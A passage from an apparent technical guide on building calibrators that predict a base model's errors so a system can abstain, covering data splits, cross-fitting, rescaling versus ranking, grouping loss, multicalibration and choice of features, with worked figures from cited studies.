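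Developers can also create more errors to train on by altering the inputs. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor for image classifiers. The monitor first trains on the classifier's right and wrong answers from the validation set. Developers then add images that have been rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted or covered in noise, and later images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. In the last stage, only half of the training examples are ordinary images. This exposes the monitor to more kinds of failure, but artificial errors may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

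Adding errors also changes what the scores mean. Take the simplest case, where the developer counts every real error k times. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the calibrator now learns

q = p / (p + k(1 − p))

If each wrong answer appears k = 4 times in the calibrator's training data, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gets a score of 0.5. The ranking of answers stays the same, and the developer can recover the probability p from the score q with p = kq / (1 − q + kq). Copying errors can keep a training procedure from ignoring them, but it adds no new information about what they have in common.

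### Dividing the data

A full set-up needs four separate groups of labelled examples. Here is one possible division of 20,000, assuming 80% accuracy on new data:

| Group | Examples | Purpose | If it overlaps with an earlier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15,000 | Train the base model | – |
| Calibrator training | 2,000 | Provide about 400 errors | Too few errors and inflated probabilities |
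| Threshold setting | 1,000 | Choose when to abstain | The calibrator looks better than it is, so the threshold is too low |
| Final test | 2,000 | Measure coverage and risk | The reported risk is too low |

A developer who chooses settings for the calibrator, such as the depth of its trees, also needs examples for that. Kamath and colleagues used 3,200 examples to train their main calibrator, 800 to choose its settings and 8,000 to test the system. They repeated the split between the first two groups ten times and averaged the results. Half of the 4,000 examples for building the calibrator came from a second dataset. In their main test, those 2,000 examples improved results more when used to build the calibrator than when added to the fine-tuning data.

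The threshold group is easy to make too small, because only the answered examples say anything about risk. Suppose the system answers 400 of them and gets 80% right. The standard error of that accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. The true accuracy at this threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 84%. Getting the standard error down to 1 point takes 1,600 answered examples. If the system answers only a quarter of its inputs, that means 6,400 labelled ones. Strict targets are harder still. If 4 of 400 answers are wrong, the measured risk is 1%, but its standard error is about 0.5 points, half the risk itself.

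Searching for a threshold also adds bias. A developer who tries many thresholds and takes the lowest one that meets the target will tend to pick one whose accuracy on those examples is high partly by chance, so accuracy on new inputs will usually be somewhat lower. To be reasonably sure of 80% accuracy from 400 answers, the developer should leave a margin and look for a threshold that gives about 84%.

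*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes a confidence threshold that failed to carry over to new tasks. The threshold was for QueryProof, an agent that turns business questions into database queries. When its confidence fell below the threshold, the agent either abstained or passed the question to a larger model. Lee chose the threshold on 80 validation tasks, where the agent handled one more task correctly with the threshold than without it. On 80 test tasks, it handled two fewer. It answered 60% of the answerable questions instead of 70%, and some of the answers it withheld were right. Differences of one or two tasks in 80 could easily be chance, which is a good reason not to choose a threshold on so few.

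Lee had also used the validation tasks repeatedly during development. Each reuse lets a developer fit the system a little more closely to those examples, even if no program trains on them. Before the final run, Lee also found five phrases in the agent's hand-written vocabulary that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and could only have come from the test set. Lee removed them, but warns that this couldn't undo earlier design decisions made with knowledge of the test questions.

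### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets a developer use the same examples for more than one purpose. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives a recipe for correcting a model's confidence scores without changing the model. The developer divides the held-out examples into five parts, fits the correction on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Each example's corrected score therefore comes from a correction fitted without that example.

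The same method works for a calibrator. In the division above, the developer could merge the calibrator and threshold groups into one set of 3,000. Each of five calibrators would train on 2,400 examples and score the other 600, and the developer would choose the threshold from all 3,000 scores. The developer would then train a final calibrator on all 3,000 examples and use that one. The threshold might be slightly off for it, because the scores came from the other five calibrators. The final test group still has to stay separate.

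The developer can also apply this idea to the base model. With 10,000 labelled examples, the developer could fine-tune five temporary base models, each on 8,000 examples, and have each one answer the 2,000 it hasn't seen. At 80% accuracy, this gives 10,000 correctness labels, about 2,000 of them for wrong answers. Both numbers are five times what a single held-out set of 2,000 would give. The developer then fine-tunes the real base model on all 10,000 examples. However, the labels describe the temporary models. The real one has had more data, so it will probably be a little more accurate, and it may make different mistakes. This version also takes six rounds of fine-tuning instead of one, so it is practical mainly for small models.

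Cross-fitting doesn't help with examples that resemble each other. If a data set contains several rewordings of one question, a random split will put some in the training part and some in the part being scored, and a calibrator can then do well by recognizing the question. Lee generated questions from templates and found that a random split made the confidence model look about five times better than leaving out a whole family of templates at a time did. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* has the same limitation, because examples from one generator end up on both sides of every split, so it also tests on a whole set not used for fitting. Near-copies between the held-out set and the fine-tuning data cause a similar problem, since the base model has in effect already been trained on those questions.

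### What the held-out set has to contain

A large, clean held-out set can still be the wrong one. QueryProof's confidence model was a logistic regression with four features: the number of table joins in the query, the query's length, the number of repair attempts and the number of problems found by automatic checks. Lee trained it to replace a hand-made rule that gave most of the development answers the same score. On the 37 answers that the agent returned in the final test, the rule did much better:

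| Confidence score | ECE | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made rule | 0.189 | 0.164 |
| Trained confidence model | 0.337 | 0.436 |

Lower is better in both columns. Of the 37 answers, 13 were wrong, so a random ranking would have an expected area of about 0.35. The trained model did worse.

Lee traces the failure to the training examples, which were all answers to answerable questions. From these, the model learned that long queries with many joins are more likely to be wrong. But in the test, the agent correctly answered all 24 of the answerable questions it attempted. All 13 errors were answers to questions where it should have asked for clarification or abstained, and the training set contained no errors of that kind. The model had learned to rate short, simple queries as more likely to be right, but such a query can be a wrong answer to a question that the database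 can't answer.

With only 37 answers, the exact figures are uncertain, but the explanation fits the pattern of errors well. More examples of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the errors. The held-out set has to include every kind of input that will reach the calibrator, including questions with no right answer if users will ask them. The proportions also matter, because a calibrator trained on half easy and half hard questions may be too pessimistic if nine in ten real questions are easy, unless its features can tell the two apart. The safest source is a random sample of real inputs, run through the same checks and filters that the finished system uses.

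### When the base model changes

Correctness labels describe one version of the base model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it again and its accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Perhaps 8% of the answers went from wrong to right and 4% went from right to wrong. In a held-out set of 2,000, 240 labels would be out of date, even though the number of right answers rose by only 80. The outdated labels would be concentrated where the new training had the most effect. A calibrator trained on the old labels would keep giving low scores to a kind of question that the base model has since learned to answer.

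The calibrator's inputs change as well, because new fine-tuning alters the base model's probabilities. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence scores before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and score. The scores got worse in 112 cases and better in 104, and 90 of the changes were statistically significant. One extra epoch could lower a score's prediction rejection ratio, a measure of ranking where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, by as much as 0.29. The best score to use also changed from epoch to epoch, so even a little extra training is a reason to check the calibrator again.

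The held-out questions and their correct answers can be reused if the developer kept them out of the new fine-tuning data. Marking the model's new answers is expensive only if people have to do it. The old labels may still have some value, since Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Correctness Models* that patterns of correctness partly carry over from one language model to another. Before paying for a full set of new marks, a developer can mark a random sample of a few hundred new answers to see how many labels have changed.

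## How can a second model know more than the first model's own confidence?

Two answers with the same MaxProb can have very different chances of being right. A calibrator can improve on MaxProb by using other information to tell them apart.

To make this precise, write η(x) for the true chance that the base model's answer to input x is correct:

η(x) = P(ŷ is correct | x)

The best possible confidence score ranks inputs by η. At a fixed coverage, the system's expected accuracy is the average of η over the inputs it answers. Suppose it answers an input with η = 0.6 and withholds its answer to one with η = 0.9. Swapping them keeps coverage the same and raises the expected number of right answers by 0.3. No swap can improve accuracy once every answered input has an η at least as high as every unanswered one. Ranking by η meets this condition at every coverage level.

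Nobody can observe η. A calibrator has access only to its features, so it can at best estimate the average η of all inputs with the same feature values. If MaxProb is the only feature, this average includes every input with the same MaxProb, however different the inputs are otherwise. Each added feature can split these inputs into smaller groups with different average η.

### Why rescaling doesn't improve the ranking

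Let s(x) be any confidence score and t a strictly increasing function, so that t(s(x)) is a rescaled version of the score. For any threshold γ,

s(x) ≥ γ exactly when t(s(x)) ≥ t(γ)

A threshold of γ on the old score therefore accepts the same inputs as a threshold of t(γ) on the new one. At any coverage, the system answers the same questions and makes the same mistakes. The risk-coverage curve and the AUROC stay the same, although ECE can fall a lot. Platt's method is a rescaling of this kind when its coefficient a is positive.

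A calibrator whose only feature is MaxProb can still change the ranking of answers if its score falls over some range as MaxProb rises. That helps only if accuracy also falls over that range.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It is a common correction for overconfident neural networks, and it divides the network's raw class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two classes,

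MaxProb = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where Δ is the gap between the two raw scores. Whatever the value of T, a larger gap gives a higher MaxProb, so the order of the inputs can't change. With three or more classes, MaxProb depends on several gaps at once, and the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give raw scores for two inputs that produce these probabilities:

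| Input | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 |
| B | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.43, 0.41, 0.16 |

Input A has the higher MaxProb at T = 1, but input B has the higher MaxProb at T = 3. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, and this lowers A's MaxProb more than B's because A's other two answers both have middling probabilities, while B has one likely alternative and one very unlikely one.

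Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because they need finely tuned raw scores. The two MaxProbs are equal at only one temperature, about 1.7 in this example, but every higher temperature reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot's measurements, discussed below, are a better reason to expect little from temperature scaling.

Some other corrections can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, so the system has to choose among the tied answers at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for abstention.

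### The same confidence with different accuracy

Varshney and colleagues found a simple case where a second model can improve on the first model's confidence. Their base model classified pairs of sentences from DNLI, a dataset built from dialogues, by whether the first sentence implied the second (entailment), contradicted it (contradiction) or did neither (neutral). Its "entailment" predictions were right 94% of the time, its "contradiction" predictions 91% and its "neutral" predictions only 76%. Calibrators that used the predicted label as a feature improved on MaxProb more on DNLI than on any of their other datasets without a change of domain.

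The predicted label helps because it can separate answers that have the same MaxProb. If we leave out the contradictions and assume equal numbers of "entailment" and "neutral" predictions, all with the same MaxProb, 85% of them are right overall. The best rescaling gives every answer a score of 0.85, while a calibrator with the predicted label as a feature can give 0.94 to answers with one label and 0.76 to answers with the other.

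| Score | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled MaxProb | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 | 85% |
| Calibrator with the label | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.68 | 94% |

If the system has to withhold half of its answers, rescaled MaxProb gives it no way to choose which ones, so the error rate stays at 15%. The calibrator keeps the "entailment" predictions, which lowers the error rate to 6%.

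The assumption of equal MaxProb matters because the label would add nothing if the base model already gave its "neutral" predictions a MaxProb of 0.76 and its "entailment" predictions 0.94. A feature helps when accuracy differs among answers with the same MaxProb, and a difference in overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

Both scores in the table are perfectly calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (2022) explains that a calibrated score only has to equal the average true probability among inputs with that score, not the true probability for each input, though people often confuse the two. Here, the answers scored 0.85 have true probabilities that average 0.85, but none of them has a true probability of exactly 0.85.

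Grouping loss is the error caused by giving the same score to answers with different chances of being right. In squared error, it is the average squared distance between each answer's true chance and the group's average, which is 0.09² = 0.0081 in this example. This is a small part of the rescaled score's total squared error of 0.1275, but removing it cuts the error rate at half coverage by more than half. A calibrator can therefore improve abstention a lot while barely changing the average squared error.

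*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to the correctness of language models' answers. It estimates a lower bound on grouping loss by splitting answers with the same confidence into subgroups and comparing their error rates. The true loss can be higher because answers within a subgroup may still differ in how likely they are to be correct.

Before building a calibrator, a developer can also test a possible feature by taking held-out answers with similar MaxProb, splitting them by that feature and comparing the accuracy of the two groups. With 200 answers in each group, the 18-point difference in this example would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 25 in each, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the difference could be mostly due to chance.

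### How much of the shortfall is a ranking problem?

Even a score that ranked inputs by η might fall short of perfect selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot measure a system's total shortfall at each coverage level as the difference between its accuracy and that of a perfect ordering, which puts every right answer before every wrong one. The average shortfall over all coverage levels equals the part of the area under the risk-coverage curve that lies above Kamath's floor.

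They bound the gap by a sum of terms with different causes:

- **Bayes noise:** some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- **Approximation error:** the base model is worse than the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error:** the confidence score doesn't order inputs by η.
- **Statistical noise:** a finite test set gives an inexact measurement. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples.
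- **Shift and imperfect training:** the data in use differ from the training data, or training stopped short of the best fit.

A calibrator on a frozen base model mainly works on the ranking error. At coverage c, this is

ranking error = (average η of the share c of inputs with the highest η) − (average η of the inputs answered)

Suppose for now that in the DNLI example, the predicted label contains all the information about an answer's chance of being right. At half coverage, rescaled MaxProb has 85% accuracy, 15 points below the 100% that a perfect ordering would give. Ranking error accounts for 9 of those points, which the calibrator removes by raising accuracy to 94%. The other 6 points come from mistakes among the "entailment" predictions. If another feature separated those mistakes from the right answers, it would show that part of the 6 points was also ranking error.

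The bound's formula for approximation error is flawed because it gives zero for any yes-or-no classifier that always answers "yes". Suppose "yes" is right 40% of the time and nothing distinguishes one question from another. At 40% coverage, the gap is 60 points, but the formulas for noise, approximation error and ranking error add up to only 40. Measuring approximation error as the shortfall from the best classifier's accuracy, which is 60% here, adds the missing 20 points. The definition of ranking error doesn't need to change.

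Rabanser and Papernot then compared confidence scores on CIFAR-100. These are their results for a small network, where lower is better in both columns:

| Method | ECE | Area above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| MaxProb with temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the avoidable area. Self-adaptive training, which changes doubtful labels during training, did a little better on area, though it left most of the calibration error. The ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks, reduced the area by about a quarter. Using a stronger base model, the larger ResNet-18, helped even more. Its area was 0.033 with plain MaxProb and 0.026 with an ensemble of five.

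A smaller test on Gemma 3, a language model from Google, gave a similar result. Temperature scaling lowered ECE without improving the ranking, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. MaxProb's area above the floor also depended heavily on the questions. On multiple-choice exam questions, it was 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are hard but not noisy.

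These comparisons use self-adaptive training and ensembles, which both change the base model and can change its answers. Neither method trains a second model on a frozen model's correctness labels, so the comparisons don't test a calibrator. Yet according to the paper's abstract, "richer, feature-aware calibrators" give better ranking.

An experiment in the appendix comes closer. Rabanser and Papernot trained ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images. After each epoch, they used the other 20% to train a small network to predict, from ResNet-18's internal features, whether ResNet-18's answer was wrong. They measured how much lower the small network's squared error was than that of ResNet-18's own estimate, 1 − MaxProb, and plotted how much this advantage had changed since the first epoch. The advantage barely changed on CIFAR-10. It grew substantially on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types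 of car, even when ResNet-18's estimate used temperature scaling.

This suggests that the internal features contain information about errors that rescaling can't supply. But a change since the first epoch doesn't show how large the advantage was, and the paper gives no risk-coverage curve for the second network. The paper is therefore strong evidence that rescaling does little to improve ranking, but only indirect evidence that a trained calibrator improves it more. More direct evidence comes from Corbière and colleagues, whose ConfidNet often beat MaxProb at finding errors.

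### What a calibrator's gain reveals about the base model

If a second model can predict the base model's errors better than the base model's own probabilities do, those probabilities must be flawed. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) identifies the flaw.

Their base model gives a probability p(x) that the answer y to a yes-or-no question is "yes", where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Its loss is the squared error (y − p)². The probability itself implies an estimate of that loss. With p = 0.8, the loss is 0.04 if the answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no", so the expected loss is

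0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If only 60% of such questions have the answer "yes", the average loss is actually 0.28. An auxiliary model could learn this from labelled examples and predict the loss more accurately than the base model does. Gollakota and colleagues call the reduction in squared error the auxiliary model's advantage.

They link this advantage to multicalibration. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies within each of a large collection of subgroups, such as long questions or customers in a particular occupation, as well as overall. To measure the failure, take a collection W of functions w(x) with values between −1 and 1:

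multicalibration error = max |E[(y − p(x)) × w(x)]|, over all w in W

If w is 1 inside a subgroup and 0 outside it, the expression is the average error of p in that subgroup, multiplied by the subgroup's share of all inputs. The functions can also depend on p, so a subgroup might be "long questions with a probability above 0.9".

Gollakota and colleagues prove that, for a suitably matched collection of functions,

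½ × (largest advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

The right-hand side allows a slightly wider class of auxiliary models than the left. An advantage of 0.02 implies a multicalibration error of at least 0.01. Conversely, a multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees that some auxiliary model in the wider class has an advantage of at least 0.01. The probabilities are off where the auxiliary model disagrees with the base model's own estimate.

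The first half of the proof carries over to a correctness calibrator. Let z be the correctness label, s the base model's confidence and g the calibrator's. Expanding the squares gives

E[(z − s)²] − E[(z − g)²] = 2 × E[(g − s)(z − s)] − E[(g − s)²]

The last term can only lower the result, so if the calibrator has the lower squared error, E[(g − s)(z − s)] must be positive. The base model's confidence therefore tends to be too low where the calibrator raises it and too high where the calibrator lowers it. In the DNLI example with s = 0.85, the calibrator moves every score by 0.09 in the right direction, and the formula gives 2 × 0.0081 − 0.0081 = 0.0081, which equals the grouping loss.

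A similar argument applies to ranking. Suppose MaxProb matched accuracy in every group of answers that the calibrator's features could identify. The calibrator's best prediction for each group is that group's accuracy, which would equal MaxProb, so the calibrator could not improve the ranking. If a well-trained calibrator ranks answers better than MaxProb, its features must therefore identify groups where MaxProb doesn't match accuracy, and its gain measures that defect in the base model.

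Failing to find a gain proves less than finding one, because the calibrator may have had the wrong features or too few errors to learn from, and the theorem covers only the kinds of auxiliary model that someone has considered. Also, squared loss at p = 0.5 is 0.25 whichever answer is right, so a model that always gives 0.5 estimates its own loss perfectly, even if 90% of the answers are "yes". A correctness calibrator avoids this problem because it predicts whether the chosen answer is right, which depends on the true answer even at p = 0.5.

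### When the defect is missing information

A calibrator may predict the base model's mistakes better because it has information that the base model lacked, which is not quite a defect in the base model. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model that screens X-rays for a medical condition. A hospital using it may also have a doctor's observations and the patient's history. Even if the model's probabilities are as good as the X-ray allows, a second model with the patient's history could predict its mistakes better than its own confidence does.

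What a calibrator's gain over the base model's own confidence means depends on the calibrator's inputs. If it uses only the base model's probability, a gain shows ordinary miscalibration, which rescaling can usually fix. If it also uses the input or the base model's internal activations, a gain shows that the base model's probability didn't fully reflect information already available to the model. If it uses an outside source, the base model's probability may already have been as accurate as the information available to it allowed.

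Some networks have two outputs, one for the answer and one for the expected error. For classification, Gollakota and colleagues conclude that the error output should offer little advantage by the end of training. If it still offers a large one, the answer output could be better. The error output may still be useful during training because it can show where the probabilities need improvement.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of auxiliary model, and defined multicalibration error as the largest calibration error in any of 13 or 15 subgroups. Auxiliary models had a larger advantage when this error was higher. The advantage was negligible, even within subgroups, for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated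 overall.

This supports the theory, but the data were tables with a modest number of columns. A language model's inputs can differ in many more ways, so good overall calibration is weaker evidence that no subgroup is badly miscalibrated.

A second model can also use this kind of information to judge whether a probability is trustworthy. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a model to withhold predictions whose probabilities were likely to be inaccurate, even if the predictions were likely to be right. In their example, a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the right prediction, but the patient's care may depend on knowing that the risk is 30%. Across image and cancer-risk tasks, their method lowered calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18–25% compared with simpler rules such as withholding the least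 confident predictions.

If the second model can find the defect, a developer could in principle repair the base model instead. Earlier work on multicalibration showed how to use each badly calibrated subgroup to correct the probabilities and reduce their squared error. The repair often won't change any answers. For example, a "neutral" prediction with a 76% chance of being right is still the best choice, because the other two labels share the remaining 24%. On a yes-or-no question, though, a reliable calibrator score of 0.3 means the opposite answer has a 70% chance of being right, so the system should switch to it instead of abstaining.

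## Which features should the calibrator see?

Features differ in how much access to the base model and how much computation they require. A commercial service may return only the text of an answer, or the text with a few probabilities. Someone who runs the model can also read its internal activations.

| Feature | Access needed | Extra computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input length, answer length, predicted label | Input and answer | Almost none |
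| Top five probabilities | Probabilities of the leading candidates | Almost none |
| Variation across dropout runs | Control over how the network runs | About 30 extra runs |
| Embedding of the input from the base model | Internal activations | Almost none |
| Embedding of the input from another model | Input | One run of the other model |
| Activations at the answer's tokens | Internal activations | Almost none |
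| Full text of the answer | Input and answer | One run of a second language model |

The easiest features to obtain can be very useful. The model's predicted label is already available, and on DNLI it separated the reliable "entailment" predictions from the unreliable "neutral" ones.

### Probabilities and lengths

Kamath and colleagues gave their random forest seven features: the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. The lower four probabilities show how the base model distributes probability among the alternatives to its top answer. For example, two answers can both have a MaxProb of 0.5, while the next candidate has 0.48 in one case and 0.05 in the other. Jiang and colleagues summarized similar information with the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one candidate has most of the probability and high when it is spread across many.

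Both groups used length as a feature, but for opposite reasons. Jiang and colleagues expected longer text to give the model more information, while Kamath and colleagues point out that a longer passage contains more possible answers. A developer doesn't have to settle this in advance, because the calibrator learns from the correctness labels whether longer text makes a correct answer more or less likely.

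To find out which features mattered, Kamath and colleagues removed them and retrained the calibrator. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset that neither model had trained on. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| Features | Area | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.47 | 56.1% |
| Without the top probability | 18.61 | 55.5% |
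| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% |
| Without any probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% |
| Without passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% |
| Without answer length | 18.60 | 55.7% |
| MaxProb, with no calibrator | 20.54 | 48.2% |

The full calibrator beats MaxProb by 2.07 points of area. Removing passage length loses 1.32 of them, or nearly two thirds of the gain.

Removing the top probability lowers performance by only 0.14 points, while removing all five probabilities lowers it by 7.94. Removing the top one alone has little effect because the other four give the forest most of the same information. The probabilities of all candidates add up to 1, so if the second to fifth add up to 0.4, the top one can't be above 0.6. Taking features out one at a time undervalues any feature that has a close substitute, so it is worth removing related features together as well.

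Two other easy-to-compute features, the question's length and the number of words it shares with the passage, didn't help. Kamath and colleagues suspect that these features relate to difficulty differently in different datasets. A long SQuAD question should be easier because it has more words to match against the passage, but a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions, which is hard for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD.

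### Variation across dropout runs

Dropout switches off a random part of a network, normally only during training. Kamath and colleagues also used it on the trained base model, running the model 30 times on each question with a different part switched off each time. They averaged the probabilities over the runs and measured how much the answer's probability varied.

The variation was a poor confidence score by itself, with an area of 28.13 (lower is better). The average did much better, at 18.35. This was slightly better than the seven-feature calibrator, even though the average needs no second model. A calibrator that used the dropout averages, the variation and the two lengths reached 17.31 and raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 60.0%.

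That is a useful gain, but it takes about 30 times as much computation per answer and requires access to the network itself. For most uses I expect the single-run calibrator to be the better choice, since its results are nearly the same as the dropout average's.

### Embeddings of the input

Lengths and probabilities contain little about what a question asks. Zhang and colleagues added that information with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. At its final layer, their base model turns each token of the question and passage into 768 numbers, written h. They averaged these over all n tokens:

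φⱼ = (1/n) Σ hᵢⱼ, summed over the tokens i, for each j from 1 to 768

The embedding gives every input 768 features, regardless of its length. Zhang and colleagues also paraphrased the passage by machine-translating it into French and back. They ran the base model on the paraphrase and appended the new embedding to the original one. Another 17 features based on the work of Kamath and colleagues, including dropout features, brought the total to 1,553.

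Their calibrator used gradient-boosted trees. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. For each test they took 4,000 questions from each of two datasets, trained on 40% of them, tuned settings on 10% and tested on the rest. The base model had trained only on SQuAD. These are the results in percent, where higher is better:

| Features | Accuracy, SQuAD + Natural Questions | AUROC | Accuracy, SQuAD + HotpotQA | AUROC |
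|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 64.8 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Kamath's features | 68.5 | 75.5 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| Embedding only | 69.5 | 76.3 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Embedding and Kamath's features | 70.3 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| The same, with paraphrased passages | 73.2 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| The same, with paraphrased questions instead | 72.5 | 78.7 | 66.8 | 67.9 |

On SQuAD and Natural Questions, coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 49.2% with MaxProb to 53.4% with Kamath's features, 59.1% with the embedding added and 60.7% with paraphrased passages. The MaxProb baseline may be too weak, because Zhang and colleagues computed it from raw scores instead of normalized probabilities. In a separate test on Natural Questions, normalizing the scores raised calibrator accuracy from 65.9% to 72.2%. The comparison with Kamath's features is more reliable because those features include normalized probabilities.

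Paraphrased passages helped on both pairs of datasets, but paraphrased questions helped on one and slightly hurt on the other. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 paraphrased questions from another version of SQuAD, 71 kept their meaning, 12 changed it and 17 were hard to judge. Paraphrasing also requires two translations and another run of the base model for every question.

The type of classifier mattered less than the features. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, given both the embedding and Kamath's features, boosted trees were 70.3% accurate, logistic regression 69.7%, and a method that copies the labels of the most similar training examples 68.9%. All three beat boosted trees given Kamath's features alone.

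Zhang and colleagues then built a calibrator that didn't use the base model's internals, answer or probabilities. It used an embedding of the question and passage from BERT, a general-purpose language model, and learned from the correctness labels. On SQuAD and Natural Questions it was 66.8% accurate, better than MaxProb but worse than Kamath's features. On SQuAD and HotpotQA it was 63.5% accurate, better than both. Because this calibrator doesn't see the base model's answer or probabilities, it can only estimate how likely the base model is to fail on a given input.

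### How much of the gain comes from recognizing the dataset?

A calibrator could do well in these tests by learning which dataset a question comes from. Zhang and colleagues plotted their embeddings along the directions that best separated four groups, the right and wrong answers from SQuAD and from HotpotQA. A straight line could almost divide the two datasets, but right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. Kamath and colleagues note that passage length also differs a lot between datasets.

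It's possible to work out how far recognition alone would go. Kamath and colleagues' base model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, and an average of 39% on the five other datasets. Suppose a score ranks every SQuAD answer above every other answer, and orders answers from the same source at random. Its risk is 19% until coverage reaches one half. At any higher coverage x, the risk is

(0.5 × 0.19 + (x − 0.5) × 0.61) / x

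The average over all coverage levels is about 0.255, or 25.5 in the units of the feature-removal table. The calibrator without probabilities, which had only the two lengths, scored 26.41. The lengths may also help predict difficulty within a dataset, but recognizing the dataset would be enough to explain that result.

A calibrator that can recognize a question's source still needs the base model's confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained a classifier on the same seven features to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used its output as the confidence score. This score's area was 24.23, worse than MaxProb's 20.54. The source is useful in combination with MaxProb because the same MaxProb can mean different accuracy on different datasets. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the base model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the others. When all the test questions came from SQuAD,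 or none did, the calibrator's advantage over MaxProb almost disappeared. Most of its gain on mixed questions therefore seems to come from correcting MaxProb for the source.

For Zhang and colleagues' calibrator, the answer is less clear. Suppose their base model, like Kamath and colleagues' similar one, was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and 43% of Natural Questions. A rule that marks every SQuAD answer "correct" and every other answer "incorrect" would then be 69% accurate, close to the 70.3% accuracy of the calibrator with the embedding and Kamath's features. But the rule's AUROC would be only 70%, against the calibrator's 77.0%, because the rule can't rank answers within a dataset. A calibrator with Kamath's features and the name of the dataset would be a better comparison, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

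In one reported test, every question came from Natural Questions, so the embeddings could not help by identifying the dataset. Adding them still raised the AUROC from 74.5% to 78.7% for DPR and from 86.6% to 92.9% for T5, so they must contain something beyond the dataset's identity. The practical gain was smaller, with coverage at 80% accuracy rising by only 1.6 percentage points for DPR and 0.9 for T5.

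These features may still mostly carry information about the question. Zhang and colleagues also used the DPR calibrator to choose among 1,000 candidate answers to each question. Its top choice was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 41.0% for DPR itself and 41.2% for a calibrator with only normalized scores. Knowing that a question is hard helps a system decide whether to answer, but not which answer to choose. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 thesis, tested a calibrator given only the question and concluded that such a calibrator partly learns difficulty from the type of question.

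The source of a question is still a legitimate feature. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that the link between an answer's probability and its correctness depends on the dataset and the version of the model. For one version of the language model Qwen3, more probable answers were more often right on mathematics problems but less often right on a test of following instructions. A developer whose users ask a stable mix of questions can use such differences. Recognizing the kind of question doesn't help when all the questions are of one kind, so it is worth comparing the calibrator with MaxProb within each kind as well as on the whole mix.

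### Internal activations

Large language models offer many more activations to read. Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of signal from a single run: the activations at one layer, token probabilities, the size and effect of each layer's contribution, and attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. These are the AUROCs on questions like those in training:

| Signals | Without a passage | With a passage |
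|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.834 | 0.929 |
| The other three | 0.832 | 0.910 |
| Selected combination | 0.839 | 0.932 |

The signals overlap heavily, so any good set of them provides most of the benefit. Removing the answer's tokens from the detector's input hurt performance more than removing the question or the passage, which suggests that the calibrator should see activations at the answer's tokens.

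A feature can be useful without directly measuring whether an answer is right. On questions with a passage, the attention features responded to whether the passage contained the answer. When they changed the detector's verdict, the new verdict was right 81% of the time, but only 11% of the time for wrong answers that appeared word for word in the passage.

Activations can also reflect simple properties of the question, such as its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would be right. It controlled for this by subtracting the part of each activation that prompt length could explain linearly.

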